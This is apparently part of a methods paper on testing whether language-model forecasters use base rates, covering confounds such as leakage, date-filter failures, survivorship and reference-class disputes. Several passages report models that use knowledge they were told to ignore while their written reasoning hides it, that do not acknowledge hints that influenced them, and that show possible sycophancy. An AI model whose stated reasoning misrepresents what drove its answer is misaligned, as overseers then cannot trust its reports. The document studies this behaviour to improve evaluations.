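### Why the quality of the plans must stay the same

Comparing forecasts for different plans can make a model seem to give weight to base rates when it doesn't. Suppose a model always starts from even odds, whatever the base rate. In a class where 10% of plans succeed, none of the plans has a signed contract, and the model gives each a 50% chance. In a class where 50% succeed, every plan has a signed contract, so the model triples the odds and gives each a 75% chance. The model's odds are three times higher in the second class and the base-rate odds are nine times higher, which gives a weight of 0.5, even though the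 true weight is zero because the model responded only to the contracts.

There are two ways to change the base rate without changing the plan. One is to state a different rate in each conversation, for example "assume that 10% of campaigns like this reach their goal" in one and "assume that 50% do" in another. The rate is presented as an assumption because a model with information about the real rate could reasonably reject a false figure.

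The other way is to change the outcome being forecast, which also works when the prompt doesn't state a rate. In Flyvbjerg's records, 40% of roads cost no more than 10% over the estimate, and 90% cost no more than 45% over. A tester could give a model the same road plan twice and ask for the chance of staying within a different one of these limits each time. If it answers 60% and 85%, its weight is about 0.5. Any reasonable forecast will give the looser limit a higher probability, so a rise alone proves little. A weight near 1 would suggest that the model's forecasts reflect how widely road costs vary, provided they are also at about the right level.

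### When the model already knows the outcome

Leakage could make a model that ignores base rates look as if it uses them. Suppose a model would give every plan a 60% chance of success, but its partial memory of the outcomes moves its forecasts to 80% for plans that succeeded and 30% for plans that failed. Its average forecast will be 35% in a class where 10% of plans succeed and 55% in a class where 50% do. These averages would give it an apparent weight of 0.37, even though it used only its memory of individual plans.

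Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that moving a forecast halfway towards the outcome removes 75% of its squared error. For a plan that failed, lowering the forecast of success from 60% to 30% cuts the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.09.

The safest plans to use in the test are those whose outcomes came after the model's release. A developer's stated training cutoff is less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt said its knowledge ran to that month. The model may have guessed, since the visit was already under discussion, but Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the release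 date instead.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this instruction and compared their forecasts on older questions with those on questions whose answers they could not have seen. The instruction removed only 48% of the gap in accuracy. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed that they were still using what they knew.

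The rest of that gap may not all come from leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, and four still did better on the earlier questions. A model's background knowledge is more current for events close to its cutoff, so comparing scores before and after the cutoff isn't enough to measure leakage. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes.

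Kickstarter campaigns finish quickly enough to test models on live plans, as Csaszar and colleagues showed, but roads and rail lines take years. For those, researchers could remove names and places, as Chen and colleagues did with founders, and rely mainly on comparing forecasts for the same plan with different base rates. Any memory of the outcome could then influence both forecasts, so it can't create a false effect of the base rate. It can still hide a real effect, because a model that is certain of the outcome will give the same forecast whatever the base rate.

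Web search is another source of leakage, so the main test should not allow it. *ForecastGym* (2026) found that date filters failed for every search provider it tested. One provider's filter let through the 61% of results that had no date, and a model using those results had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the prediction market's score on live evidence. A date filter also can't correct the ranking of results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about its virology institute, which became famous only later. Missing pages can also be a clue, according to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). A separate version of the test could give models a search tool limited to pages that researchers had saved when each plan was new.

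### Missing failures and unfinished plans

Failed plans leave fewer records, so the sample should come from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every campaign launched in a given month or every road a ministry approved in a given year.

Even a complete list can reveal the answer if some plans are unfinished. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who knew the question had been settled by 2025 could work out the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if researchers study ten-year rail projects after five years and keep only those with a final outcome, most will be cancellations.

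A plan's measured outcome can depend heavily on its age. In Tang and Carson's portfolio, the fund had written off none of the 73 investments it made in the previous two years, 14% of those aged two to three years, and about 30% of older ones. The year of investment alone ranked 72% of pairs correctly across the whole portfolio. Researchers should therefore measure the outcome of every plan in a class at the same age, and include only plans that have reached that age.

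Some failures will still be missing. Tang and Carson's decks with known outcomes all came from companies the fund had backed, so anyone using them in a test should tell the model that the company had received funding.

### Disputed reference classes

A model may use a different reference class from the researchers and still be right. Of the 30 Kickstarter projects in Csaszar and colleagues' first round, 37% reached their goal, compared with 12% of the software projects. For a new app, a model could reasonably start from either figure, as long as it lowers the 37% because the project is software.

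Before running the test, researchers could ask several people who haven't seen the outcomes to list reasonable reference classes for each plan. The model could use any class listed, and researchers would compare its figure with the record for that class. They should then repeat the analysis using each person's list separately. If a model seems to use the outside view with one list but not another, the test has not settled the question for those plans.

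### Reciting a base rate without using it

A model could write that 90% of similar ventures fail and then give a forecast based entirely on the pitch. Its written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has done this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt one at a time. Across 1,303 comparisons, the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the change in the reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

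Models also use information without mentioning it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged a hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had influenced their answer. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The weight deals with both problems, because it depends on how the forecast changes and not on how the model explains it.

### Which result would support which answer

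Researchers should decide before the test what counts as a high or low weight, perhaps above 0.8 and below 0.2. Those limits are arbitrary, but setting them in advance prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the results.

| Figure for the class alone | Weight when the prompt states no rate | Weight when it states one | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | High | The model uses the outside view unasked |
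| Right | Low | High | It knows the record but doesn't apply it to the plan |
| Wrong | Low | High | It can use the record but needs someone to supply it |
| Right | Low | Low | It knows the record but doesn't use it even when reminded |

A model in the top row would count as a full yes only if it also named the reference class in its advice and gave a verdict consistent with its estimate. A model that uses the base rate in its forecasts but omits it from its advice doesn't give the user the outside view. If the omission occurs only when the user wrote the plan, sycophancy is the likely cause. If the model gives the base rate less weight only for the persuasive rewrite, the vivid pitch is leading it to neglect the base rate.

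Many models may fall between the limits. A model with a weight of 0.5 would triple a plan's odds when the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, although it should multiply them by nine. Such a model supplies part of the outside view. If it otherwise starts from even odds, its forecasts will still be too high for plans that rarely succeed.
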